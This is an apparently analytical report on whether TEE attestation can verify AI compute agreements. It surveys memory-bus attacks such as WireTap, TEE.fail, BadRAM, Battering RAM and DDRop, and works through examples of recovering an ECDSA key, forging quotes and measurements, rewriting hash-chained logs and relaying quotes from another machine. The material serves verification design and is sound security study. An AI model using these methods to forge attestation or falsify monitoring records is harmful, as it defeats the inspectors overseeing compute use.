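Intel's signing enclaves use ECDSA, the signature scheme that TPM-FAIL attacked by timing. Each signature uses a secret number k, called a nonce, which is unrelated to the nonce that a verifier sends with its request. The signer multiplies a public point P on an elliptic curve by k and publishes a number r taken from the result. Nobody knows a practical way to recover k from r, so k stays secret as long as nobody can observe the multiplication.

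Software speeds up this multiplication with a table. Suppose, in ordinary decimal numbers, that k is 4,725. The program first prepares a table of 0P, 1P, 2P and so on up to 9P. It then works through the digits of k:

1. It looks up 4P.
2. It multiplies by ten and adds 7P, which gives 47P.
3. It multiplies by ten and adds 2P, which gives 472P.
4. It multiplies by ten and adds 5P, which gives 4,725P.

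The order in which the program uses the table's entries is secret. Here it used entries 4, 7, 2 and 5, which are the digits of k. The entries themselves are public, because anyone can calculate multiples of a public point.

Real programs split k into groups of bits. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k requires 64 lookups.

Table lookups can leak through the cache, since reading entry 7 touches a different address from reading entry 2. Careful signing software therefore uses constant-time code, which reads all 16 entries at every lookup and keeps only the one it needs, so the timing and the sequence of addresses are the same for every k.

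However, the program still has to copy the chosen entry somewhere. If that copy reaches main memory, it crosses the wires as one of only 16 possible ciphertexts. An observer who knows each entry's ciphertext at that address can identify the copy and learn four bits of k. After 64 lookups, the observer has all of k. The dictionary of ciphertexts has to be for the address where the copy is written, because the same entry encrypts differently at other addresses.

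The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap uses deterministic encryption to build an oracle, a way to learn about a secret that the attacker cannot read directly. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because it hides which addresses a program uses and how long it takes, but not whether two stored values are equal.

### From the secret number to the private key

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates s from the hash of the message h, the private key d and the secret number k:

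s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

Here n is a large public number that belongs to the chosen curve, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Whoever receives a signed quote can work out h and read r and s. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k, which has too many possible solutions to be useful. Once an observer learns k, only d is unknown. Multiplying both sides by k gives

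s·k = h + r·d mod n

and subtracting h and dividing by r gives

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

A small example uses n = 23, h = 10, r = 4 and s = 3, and an observer who has learned from the memory traffic that k = 5. Then

s·k − h = 3 × 5 − 10 = 5

and the observer has to divide 5 by 4. In this arithmetic, dividing by 4 means multiplying by the number that turns 4 into 1. That number is 6, since 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 23. So

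d = 5 × 6 = 30 = 7 mod 23

and the private key is 7. To check this, put 7 back into the signing formula. The top of the fraction is 10 + 4 × 7 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 15, and 15 divided by 5 is 3, the value of s in the signature.

With n = 23, anyone could try all 22 possible values of k. The real n has about 256 bits, so there are roughly 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. But calculating the key from a known k is just as easy with large numbers.

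One signature is enough to recover the signing key, because the memory traffic can reveal its secret number k in full. TPM-FAIL needed many signatures because each timing revealed only a little about the secret number. If the observer misses one group of four bits of k, there are only 16 candidates for the key, which the observer can check against the public key. A state can also request as many quotes as it likes from its own server. Choosing a new k for every signature normally protects the signer, but here each new signature gives the state another chance to record a complete k.

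### Membuster and the $170,000 analyzer

Researchers took about five years to get from reading memory traffic to stealing keys from the current type of server memory.

| | Membuster (2020) | WireTap (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel desktop processor, DDR4 memory | Intel server processors, DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD server processors, DDR5 memory |
| Equipment | Commercial memory analyzer; one model cost $170,000 | Second-hand parts, under $1,000 | Second-hand parts, under $1,000 |
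| Reported time | A few seconds of recording | Up to 45 minutes | About three minutes |
| What it read | Addresses | Encrypted data | Encrypted data |
| What it obtained | Words from documents and emails | SGX attestation key | Intel's PCK; keys of protected programs on both makers' processors |

Lee and colleagues presented the Membuster attack at USENIX Security in 2020. They read the memory addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted because ordinary memory chips could not otherwise find the data. They would have learned nothing from comparing ciphertexts, because their desktop processor still had the counters.

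Researchers put an interposer between a memory module and its socket and connected it to an analyzer that could record about 16 seconds of traffic. One target was Hunspell, a widely used spell checker, running inside an enclave. Hunspell keeps its dictionary in memory, with different words at different addresses, so the addresses it reads show which words are in the document.

The cache hid much of this, since the processor does not go to main memory for a word it has just looked up. The researchers therefore changed the operating system's SGX driver to confine the dictionary to a small part of the cache, where its entries kept pushing each other out. For a document of 10,000 random words, the share they recovered rose from 44% to 96%. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder because its words repeat so often, and they recovered 85% of it after also running other programs to keep that part of the cache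 busy. Each figure comes from a single run because the researchers had limited access to the analyzer.

Membuster could read data but not sign anything, so it would not have helped a state forge its records. It matters here mainly because it showed how whoever controls the operating system can force data out of the cache and onto the wires, which the later attacks also had to do.

The $170,000 price tag has been misleading. It was the purchase price of one analyzer, and Lee and colleagues also found models to rent for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. They used an analyzer belonging to the memory maker SK Hynix, which took part in the research. Chuang and colleagues call $170,000 a vast overestimate of what such an attack costs. The price may have deterred hobbyists, but even the full amount would have been trivial for a state.

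### WireTap

By 2025, Intel's servers no longer used the counters, so comparing ciphertexts had become worthwhile. To compare them, an attacker has to record the data itself, which is harder than recording addresses. Lee and colleagues calculated that one common type of DDR4 memory transfers 17.88 gibibytes of data a second, four times the volume of the addresses.

In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University slowed the memory traffic until cheap equipment could capture it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built a passive interposer, which only reads the traffic, from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They used it to extract the attestation key from Intel's Quoting Enclave. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took 45 minutes or less.

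An attacker with that key can sign a report for any SGX enclave, including one that never ran. The software attacks Foreshadow and SGAxe did the same years earlier, but Intel could patch the leaks they used.

Intel described WireTap as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, which might have led operators to conclude that newer machines were safe.

### TEE.fail and Intel's PCK

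Later the same month, the WireTap researchers and their colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5. Chuang and colleagues report that the interposer again cost under $1,000 and that the work needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons. They read its signals with outdated logic analyzers (instruments that record digital signals) not designed for this purpose. The Intel processor they attacked was a fifth-generation Xeon.

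The server caused more difficulty than the wires. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before SGX or TDX will run. Eight DDR5 modules have 16 separate channels, and the equipment could monitor only one. The researchers worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the channels, then changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through the monitored channel. They also forced that data out of the cache and controlled the enclave's progress so that their recordings matched the right step of the calculation.

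The attack requires control of the operating system, so a technician who can reach the machine but cannot log in would be unable to carry it out. A state has both kinds of access to its own servers. According to Schneier's post on the attack, it takes three minutes. That almost certainly doesn't include building the interposer or working out the memory layout, but a state would need to do these only once for each server model.

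TEE.fail also recovered a more valuable key than WireTap did. The researchers recorded the encrypted memory traffic of the Provisioning Certification Enclave as it signed, and extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Both SGX and TDX quotes depend on this enclave. With the PCK, the researchers could create their own attestation keys outside any enclave and certify them as Intel's software would. Quotes signed with those keys have a valid certificate chain to Intel's root key. The researchers used the PCK to forge quotes and to present another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

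The machine's status was "UpToDate", meaning Intel's signed list showed nothing wrong with its version. Rejecting outdated machines is the main defense against the software attacks in the previous section, but a verifier who did so would have accepted this one. Chuang and colleagues believe they were the first to fully extract an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status.

The theft would be hard to detect afterward. A passive interposer changes nothing that the processor reads, so no check inside the chip fails. Memory modules sit in sockets, so a technician can remove the interposer and put the module back. Unlike the fuse-burning attack on AMD's Milan processors, this one leaves the processor unaltered, so the chip would still respond correctly to an inspector's tests.

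A state would still have to attack each server it wanted to misreport, but not each processor. Johnson and colleagues explain that a server with several processors generates one shared set of root keys when its owner first sets it up, and that its PCK comes from that set. A server with two processors therefore requires one extraction. The thirteen servers in the earlier example would require thirteen extractions, and the state could move the same interposer from one server to the next.

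Updates make a stolen PCK less useful than a stolen AMD root seed, because the state would have to extract a new PCK after each TCB recovery. If the new version leaks in the same way, the state could do this by reinstalling the interposer and recording another signature.

### Programs on AMD servers

Deterministic encryption leaked information on AMD servers before anyone attached an interposer. SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from changing a virtual machine's memory but let it read the ciphertext, which Intel's TEEs do not allow. Wilke's doctoral dissertation at the University of Lübeck showed that a hostile hypervisor could learn about the data by watching the ciphertext for changes, using only software.

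AMD responded in its Zen 5 processors with Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. It does not change the encryption, so the same repeating ciphertexts still cross the wires to the memory modules.

TEE.fail recovered private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine with Ciphertext Hiding on a Zen 5 server. The attack worked even though OpenSSL's developers had already taken the usual precautions by making its ECDSA code constant-time.

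The researchers said they extracted "cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP" (The Hacker News, 2025), but the kinds of keys differed. On Intel, they included the PCK, which can certify any statement about any software. On AMD, they belonged to a program inside the virtual machine. AMD's attestation key, the VCEK, stays with the Secure Processor, and the researchers did not report extracting it or forging an AMD attestation report.

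Whether a program's key is useful to a state depends on how the log works. Suppose approved logging software in an AMD virtual machine creates a signing key when it starts and puts a hash of the public key into the attestation report. The verifier checks that report once, then accepts any log entry signed with that key. The state could record the memory traffic while the software signs a single entry, calculate the private key, and sign invented entries on another computer. The log would then be false even though AMD's report was genuine and its measurement correct.

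The software can avoid this weakness by putting each new head of the hash chain into a fresh attestation report, as described at the start. The Secure Processor then signs the log directly, so there is no program key to steal. Requesting a report for each signature is slower than signing with a program key, but this should not matter for a log that needs a signature every hour.

Programs on Intel servers have the same problem. Secret Network, the blockchain in the SGX.Fail research, shares one master key among the enclaves that run it. The TEE.fail team could have used its stolen PCK to join the network under false pretenses, but instead it read a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave and used that to obtain the master key. Even if Intel fully secured its own signing enclaves, other programs' keys would remain exposed.

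### Why an update cannot fix the encryption

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix, since both consider physical attacks out of scope. AMD acknowledged that the researchers had compromised "the confidentiality of encrypted data during runtime", and Intel confirmed that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6.

Intel told the researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption engine through microcode, which controls how the cores carry out instructions. The engine is separate circuitry that data passes through on its way to memory. Even if Intel could reprogram the engine, it would need somewhere to store the counters. A terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, the unit in which the processor reads and writes. Each block would need a counter, and the counters would need a tree to protect them. Intel originally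 dropped the scheme because of this overhead.

Some Intel processors offer an integrity mode, which stores a short check value with each block of memory. The processor calculates this value from the ciphertext, the address, some status bits and a secret key. The mode can detect changes to a block, but it does not detect a passive interposer, which only reads the traffic. None of the inputs is a write counter, so the mode does not stop ciphertexts from repeating.

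Changing the software would help more. A signing program can combine a table entry with a new random number before storing it, so that the same entry no longer produces the same ciphertext. Intel could rewrite its signing enclaves this way and release the new version through TCB recovery. A verifier who then refused the old version would close this route to the PCK, even though the encryption had not changed. But the programmers would have to find every place where the code stores a secret-dependent value with few possibilities, because a state's laboratory could exploit any one they missed. The developers of every other program that holds a key would have to do the same.

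Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. A lasting fix requires processors with redesigned memory encryption, so affected servers will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

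## Changing memory traffic so that a genuine chip signs a false measurement

Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines use main memory to store program data, the measurement that will appear in the next attestation report, and the tables that specify which software may use which memory. Anyone who can change the measurement or the tables can make a genuine chip sign a false statement without learning any key. Since 2024, researchers have built three devices that do this by interfering with memory modules or the wires to them, and the parts for the most expensive one cost $159.

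### Old data that still decrypts

Suppose a protected program keeps a count of completed jobs at one address in memory. It writes 12, which the processor encrypts as B41E, and later writes 60, which becomes 07D9. If somebody then puts B41E back at the same address, the processor decrypts it and reads 12. The processor doesn't detect the change, because it made B41E itself with the right key and for the right address.

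Putting back old data in this way is called a replay. It works because the memory has no freshness protection, so the processor can't tell old data from current data. The flash storage of the firmware TPMs described earlier had the same weakness. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, in which an old line looks as valid as a new one.

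A replay works only if the attacker returns the old ciphertext to the address it came from and the key has not changed in the meantime. AMD gives each protected virtual machine a new key, so an attacker cannot replay one machine's data into another. But the Secure Processor encrypts its own records with a single key that lasts until the server restarts.

In its stronger mode, TDX stores a 28-bit check value with each 64-byte block of memory. An attacker who invents a ciphertext has about a 1 in 268 million (2²⁸) chance of matching the check value, and a wrong guess makes the processor mark the block as unusable. However, the check does not stop an attacker who restores an old block together with its old check value, because the two still match.

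De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, a conference talk, compared what each design's encryption guarantees:

| | Secrecy | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGX on current servers | Yes | No | No |
| TDX | Yes | Yes, in the stronger mode | No |
| SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |

Intel and AMD rely on access rules instead of freshness checks. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to protected pages, so software should be unable to restore old ciphertext. Wilke (2025) observes in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* that this protection fails if an attacker can change memory by a route the rules do not cover. The dissertation includes the full BadRAM paper, which describes such a route.

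### BadRAM

Every memory module carries a small chip that lists the module's size and other properties. The BIOS reads this list at startup and sets up the processor's memory controller to match. Nothing authenticates the list, and counterfeiters have altered it to sell fake modules.

The BadRAM researchers changed the list so that a module reported twice its real size, which made the processor use one more address bit than the module had. For example, a module might have eight locations, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, but report sixteen. The processor would treat 0101 and 1101 as different places, but the module would ignore the first digit, so both addresses would reach location 101. Engineers call two such addresses aliases.

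AMD's RMP, the table of page owners, lists the aliases as two separate pages. If a protected virtual machine owns 0101 and the hypervisor owns 1101, the processor lets the hypervisor write to 1101, which changes the virtual machine's data. The hypervisor can also use aliases to edit the RMP, which AMD does not encrypt.

With this access, the researchers copied an approved virtual machine's encrypted launch digest over that of an altered one, a forgery that RMPocalypse later achieved in software. The old ciphertext decrypts correctly only on its original page of memory, so they had to place the altered machine's records on that same page.

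The forgery passed both of AMD's checks. In the first, a customer supplies the expected digest in advance, and the Secure Processor refuses to run the virtual machine if the digest in its records does not match. In the second, the customer asks the running virtual machine for a report, in which the Secure Processor signs the recorded digest. The researchers ran the whole attack on an EPYC 7313P server with one altered memory module. Their altered virtual machine contained a backdoor that would pass the customer's disk-encryption key to the hypervisor, and its report was identical to the clean machine's.

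The equipment for rewriting a module's list cost about $10, and the researchers needed physical access to the module only once. Manufacturers lock the list on most modules, but anyone with physical access can unlock it. At least two desktop modules on sale had unlocked lists, which software alone might be able to rewrite, but these modules did not fit the test server. A state with its own BIOS might not need to alter a module, since the BIOS could configure the memory controller with the wrong size. The researchers described this attack but did not build it.

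Intel's designs resisted BadRAM. Early SGX detected replayed data, so aliases revealed only which addresses an enclave had written to. Newer Intel servers run a trusted program at startup that checks for aliases. When the researchers put altered memory modules into a TDX server, the server booted but did not start TDX or SGX.

Researchers reported BadRAM to AMD on 26 February 2024 and published it on 10 December. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* reports that AMD issued firmware that checks the memory configuration as the processor starts. A verifier can therefore block the original BadRAM attack by rejecting older firmware, except on Milan processors whose root seed the state has extracted.

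But a startup check does not detect later changes in the memory's behavior. The BadRAM paper warned that a device attached to the module could behave normally during the check and misbehave afterward.

### Battering RAM

The same research group built such a device within a year. Battering RAM, published in 2025, is an interposer for DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, puts the cost at less than 50 euros.

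During startup, the board passes every signal through unchanged, so the processor's check finds no aliases. Once the server is running, the attacker makes the board alter addresses on their way to the memory module. Two addresses then reach the same location, as in BadRAM, but only when the attacker wants them to. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes this as evading a static check, one that examines memory only at startup.

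Battering RAM again forged the launch digest on AMD servers, despite the firmware AMD had issued. The attack went further on Intel servers with SGX, where it extracted a key.

The difference arises because AMD's virtual machines each have their own encryption key, while all the SGX enclaves on one of these Intel servers share one. Suppose an enclave closes and the operating system gives its memory to a new enclave that the state wrote. If the state replays the closed enclave's old ciphertext at the same address, the processor decrypts it for the new enclave. Replay, which otherwise only changes what a program reads, then lets the state read another program's secrets.

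The team used this access to extract the machine's SGX provisioning key, which Intel relies on to certify attestation keys. A state with that key could sign false quotes elsewhere, much as it could after TEE.fail.

Intel and AMD again answered that physical attacks were outside their threat models. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can patch the flaw. Intel pointed customers to a newer form of its memory encryption that supports several keys and is available on some Xeon processors. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, wrote in a blog post that TDX uses this newer form and that the attack did not apply directly to it. The researchers could not test TDX because it runs on DDR5 servers and their board fitted only DDR4. Intel said that the optional integrity mode dealt with the underlying weakness.

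### DDRop

DDR5 uses a redesigned command format that makes Battering RAM's method of altering addresses impractical. DDRop, published in September 2026, discards writes and leaves addresses unchanged.

A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. If it finds one, it discards the command and sends an alert to the processor. The DDRop board introduces an error into a chosen write command and blocks the alert. The module discards the write and keeps the old data, while the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The attacker therefore no longer has to copy the old ciphertext and put it back.

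The parts for one device cost $159 when the researchers bought enough for ten. That figure excludes assembly and design, but the team has published its designs, so a state would not have to repeat that work. A person can install the board in minutes. It runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas the board used for TEE.fail needed the memory slowed down, which software might notice. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the team's claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

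The main target was the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into memory locations. A hypervisor that could edit them could map any memory on the server into a virtual machine, so TDX allows only Intel's TDX module to edit them. TDX also encrypts the tables with the virtual machine's own key.

When a virtual machine needs another page for its page tables, the hypervisor provides one, and the TDX module clears it by writing empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page's old contents become part of the page tables. An attacker who controls the virtual machine can arrange for the page to already hold data encrypted with the same key and at the same address, which then decrypts into entries of the attacker's choice.

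An inspected state could use this to give altered logging software the measurement of the approved version:

1. The state starts the altered software in a virtual machine. The TDX module correctly measures it and stores the result in the machine's control record, which is encrypted in main memory.
2. The state prepares a page with false table entries and has the hypervisor offer that page for the machine's page tables. The board discards the writes that should have cleared it.
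3. The false entries connect the virtual machine to its own control record, which it should never be able to reach.
4. The virtual machine replaces its measurement with the approved one, which is not secret.
5. When the verifier sends a nonce, the TDX module produces a report with the approved measurement, and Intel's Quoting Enclave signs it.

The researchers demonstrated this forgery with their own virtual machine. They describe the page-table trick as fully deterministic, so it does not require the many failed attempts that a voltage glitch does.

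As with the TPM reset, the resulting quote is genuine and fresh, and its information about the TDX firmware is correct. Only the software's identity, which a verifier needs most, is false.

### What Intel's stronger mode stops

TDX has two integrity modes. The default, called logical integrity, marks each block of memory as belonging to a protected virtual machine or not. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the 28-bit check value. Which results hold depends on the mode:

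| Result of DDRop on TDX | Default mode | Stronger mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another virtual machine's memory | Yes | No |
| Switching another virtual machine into debug mode | Yes | No |
| Forging the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

The check value is calculated with a secret key. When one virtual machine uses false page tables to interfere with another's memory, it uses the wrong key. The processor detects the mismatch in the stronger mode, but in the default mode the interference succeeds. The researchers turned on debugging by scrambling part of the victim's control record. Each try had an even chance of success, as in RMPocalypse. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory unencrypted and restore the original record, and the victim's attestation still looked normal.

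None of this protects a verifier from the forged measurement. The virtual machine writes to its own control record with its own key, so the processor calculates a correct check value for the false data. The cleared page table doesn't stop the attack either, because discarding a write leaves the old data and its matching check value in place.

Intel's stronger mode therefore gives a cloud customer considerable protection. The customer has no reason to tamper with its own virtual machine, and the danger is that a neighbor or the hypervisor will interfere with it. In an AI agreement, the state would own every virtual machine on the server and could forge the one that makes the report, so Intel's answer to Battering RAM, though reasonable for the customer, does not carry over to the inspector.

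In the default mode, the state could also falsify log entries through debug mode, as RMPocalypse allowed on AMD. A verifier who could insist on the stronger mode would prevent this, but the state could still forge the measurement.

### What the researchers showed on AMD

DDRop's board can also discard writes from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, so that the machine keeps using old data. That could corrupt a log, for example by keeping a job counter at an earlier value. But De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged an attestation only for TDX.

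AMD's Secure Processor keeps the launch digest in memory that also lacks freshness protection, and BadRAM and Battering RAM both forged the digest by replay on DDR4 servers. Nobody has reported forging it on a DDR5 server by discarding writes, which gives an attacker less control than writing arbitrary data, but the lack of a published forgery is weak reassurance. A state may not need to discard writes, because XCA's Mior attack forged the measurement in software on a DDR5-generation AMD processor before AMD fixed the flaw in August 2026.

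| | BadRAM (2024) | Battering RAM (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Module reports twice its real size, so two addresses reach one location | Board redirects addresses while the server runs | Board discards chosen writes |
| Memory | DDR4 and DDR5 modules; forgery shown on DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Parts | About $10 | Under €50 | $159 |
| False measurement from a genuine chip | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP | TDX |
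| Stolen signing key | None | SGX provisioning key | None |
| Startup checks for aliases | Detect it | Do not detect it | Do not apply, since it creates no aliases |

### A stolen key and an installed device

For an inspector, the most useful difference between the attacks is whether the state's equipment has to be in the server during the forgery. A state that has extracted a key can remove its equipment, close the case and sign false quotes on a laptop for as long as the verifier accepts the certificate, even if the server is running something else or is switched off. To forge a measurement with DDRop, the state needs the board in place when it creates the false measurement.

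In practice, the board will usually stay installed longer than that, because technicians ordinarily have to shut a server down to remove a memory module, which ends the virtual machine and erases the false measurement. While the virtual machine runs, it can answer any number of nonces without further tampering. After any restart, planned or not, the state needs the board in place to forge the measurement again.

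An added board gives an inspector something to look for, though the chance of finding it depends on how the inspection works. BadRAM is a partial exception because it adds no board. The only physical evidence it leaves is a memory module whose internal list doesn't match its real size. An inspector could compare the two, as long as they didn't read the module through the state's own BIOS.

Because the board must be in place at the right moment, a state may need more boards to forge measurements than to steal keys. One key-stealing interposer is enough for the thirteen servers in the earlier example, but forging measurements on all thirteen at once would take thirteen DDRop boards, or about $2,070 in parts. A state can easily afford that, but each additional board gives an inspector another chance to find one, and every technician who services those servers would have to know about the boards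 or be kept away.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending TEEs against these attacks, notes that tightly guarded data centers make it harder to install an interposer. In an inspected state's data center, however, the guards would work for the state and would protect the boards from the inspector.

A TCB recovery forces a state with a stolen PCK to extract a new one, but a state with an installed board has no stolen key to replace. It can accept every update and let the chip sign with its newest key, as long as none of them changes the step that the board exploits. AMD's response to BadRAM shows that an update can sometimes change that step, and Battering RAM shows how quickly new attack hardware can get around the fix.

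A state that had stolen a server's key could also answer at once if a verifier unexpectedly demanded a quote from that server. A state relying on a board would need the server to be running already with the false measurement in place, or would have to find an excuse for the delay while it set this up.

Battering RAM needs its board present for each forgery on an AMD server, but not on an SGX server. There, the state can install the board once, extract the provisioning key and remove the board before anyone arrives. An inspector who then finds ordinary memory modules in the SGX server knows that no board is changing its memory now, but not that the key is still secret.

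## What a fabricated record must satisfy, and which checks it passes

An inspector can open only a few servers during a visit. For the rest, the verifier has to rely on each server's log and the quotes that authenticate it. How useful a stolen key or false measurement is to the state depends on what the verifier compares these records with.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the main fields to compare in a TDX quote, including the measurement of the virtual machine at launch, four registers for software loaded later, the TDX firmware version, and the machine's security settings. Like an AMD report, the quote also has a free field that can hold the nonce and the head of the hash chain. Someone with the signing key can put anything in these fields but can't alter the certificate that accompanies the quote, because Intel signed it.

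| Check | State with a stolen signing key | State whose genuine chip signs a false measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to the chip's maker | Passes | Passes |
| Signature matches the certificate | Passes | Passes |
| Quote contains the verifier's latest nonce | Passes at any time | Passes while the altered software is running |
| Measurement is on the approved list | Passes, because the state writes in an approved value | Passes, because the attack replaces the real value |
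| Hash chain is consistent | Passes | Passes |
| Counters and times are in order | Passes if the state supplies them | Passes if the state supplies them |
| Logs from different machines agree | Passes if the state writes all the logs | Passes if the state controls all the logging software |
| Log agrees with outside evidence | The key does not help | The false measurement does not help |

Reading protected data does not let a state pass any of these checks unless that data includes a key the logging software uses to sign entries.

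The nonce must not come from the machine being checked, which could otherwise prepare a quote in advance, as Sardar (2026) explains in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a draft guide to designing remote attestation. A state with a stolen key can pass the nonce check anyway, because it can sign a quote for whatever nonce arrives.

The approved list offers little protection because the state had to install the approved software, so it can calculate the same hash as the verifier. If the state writes the entry itself, it can also choose the counter values and times, and even a genuine counter may be open to the rollback described earlier.

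Comparing machines can work well when different people own them. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, if several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result. But a state controls all the machines in its own data center, so if a job ran on two servers, the state can invent matching entries for both.

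### Forged quotes that passed

Chuang and colleagues tested the first few checks with the PCK they had stolen in the TEE.fail attack. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, they made a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard verification with the best possible status, "UpToDate".

Intel's verification software checks the certificates, the signature and the version, and leaves the verifier to decide which measurements to accept, so this result was not a malfunction. A verifier with a list of approved measurements would have rejected that quote, whose measurement was nonsense. But a state would copy a measurement from the list, and its quote would pass.

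According to the same essay, the WireTap researchers used a forged SGX quote to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain. The network then sent them the secret seed that its members share.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. TDX is supposed to prevent operators from seeing pending trades and profiting by trading ahead of them. The team showed how a dishonest operator could extract the system's secrets and trade ahead without anyone noticing.

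Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy, not the production system. Production operators must use approved cloud providers, and BuilderNet checks their network addresses against a list as well as their quotes, so a forged quote alone would not have been enough to join.

Flashbots' answer is reasonable for BuilderNet, because the cloud companies assign the addresses and the operators cannot easily fake them. It wouldn't help an arms-control verifier much, since the state assigns the addresses in its own data center. Other blockchain networks reacted similarly. The essay found that every network that published a response to these attacks already had admission rules beyond a valid quote or added some afterward.

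A forged processor quote also undermines the evidence about the GPUs, because nothing then guarantees that the program collecting their attestations ran or that the GPUs are in that server. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications under TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed the NVIDIA check while running with no TEE protection.

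The borrowed attestation was genuine and correctly described the GPU that had produced it. A state could keep one honest machine to supply such attestations. To catch this, the verifier would have to record each GPU's identity and check whether the same GPU appeared in two servers' records.

### Replacing one entry in a log

Suppose a server logs the GPU-hours it used on each of three days as 40, 95 and 60. The 95 includes a forbidden training run, so the state wants to change that entry to 15.

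To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a toy hash, which multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after division by 187. The chain starts at zero, so the first entry, 40, gives a hash of 40. The second entry, 95, gives 10 × 40 + 95 = 495, which leaves a remainder of 121. The third, 60, gives 10 × 121 + 60 = 1,270, which leaves 148. Unlike a real hash, this one is easy to reverse, but the chain works the same way.

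The signatures use the small RSA key from the section on voltage faults. A signature is valid if dividing its cube by 187 leaves a remainder equal to the hash. A real quote would cover the nonce and measurement too.

| Day | True entry | Hash | Signature | False entry | Hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 95 | 121 | 110 | 15 | 41 | 167 |
| 3 | 60 | 148 | 91 | 60 | 96 | 46 |

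Changing the second entry also changes the third hash, although the third entry is the same. The state would have genuine signatures for the old hashes, 121 and 148, but would need the signing key to sign the new ones, 41 and 96.

A verifier that receives the false log recalculates the chain, gets 40, 41 and 96, as listed, and then checks the signatures. For the last one, 46³ is 97,336, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 187, so the signature is valid. The other two are also valid, and nothing in the file shows that another version existed.

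The verifier can detect the false log if the state sent it the hash at the end of the second day. The verifier then holds 121 with a valid signature, while the false log has 41 in the same place. With a real hash function, the state could not find another entry that produced the hash it had already sent. The verifier would also have two valid signatures from one key on two versions of the same day, which it could show to other parties to the agreement.

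A copy of the third day's hash would also expose the change, because 148 does not match 96, but a copy of the first day's hash would not, since both logs begin with 40. The verifier therefore needs a hash from the altered entry or a later one that the state released before making the change. Somebody else, such as a foreign archive, could keep the copy, as long as the state could not replace it.

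### Lying at the time and lying later

Early copies of the hash can expose a state that alters its records later, but not one that falsified them from the start. If the state had decided on the second day to report 15, it would have sent the verifier the hash 41 that evening, and every later record would have matched.

Forging live answers is a different task from rewriting past records, because the state must have each false entry ready before the next hash is due. It can rewrite past records after seeing what the verifier has found out, but only for a period for which nobody outside holds a hash. Suppose a defector reveals in March that a certain building was unusually busy in January. The state can add a harmless project to January's log to explain the activity, unless it handed over its hashes in January, in which case it has to rely on what it wrote then.

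The verifier can limit the time available to fabricate a record by fixing both ends of a period. It might send a random number at noon, which the logging software adds to the chain, and require the new head of the chain by one o'clock. The state could not have finished that hour's chain before noon, because it didn't know the number, and it cannot change the hour's entries after one o'clock. The state can still lie, because a program could prepare false entries in advance and insert the random number when it arrives.

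A signature does not show when it was made, so a state that steals a key in June can use it to sign records for January if the key matches the firmware the server used in January. A stolen Milan root seed always yields that key. If the state instead has a genuine chip sign a false measurement, the report still correctly lists the firmware the chip is running, so the state would have to reinstall January's version before producing records for January.

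### Genuine quotes from the wrong machine

A state may be able to mislead a verifier without forging anything. When the verifier asks about server A, which is running forbidden work, the state could forward the request to server B, which is running the approved software. B's quote would be fresh and genuine, its measurement correct, and its log true, but the state would be falsely presenting them as describing A.

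*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of relay attacks, in which a compromised computer reports the properties of another system under the attacker's control as its own. An inspected state controls all of its servers and the network between them.

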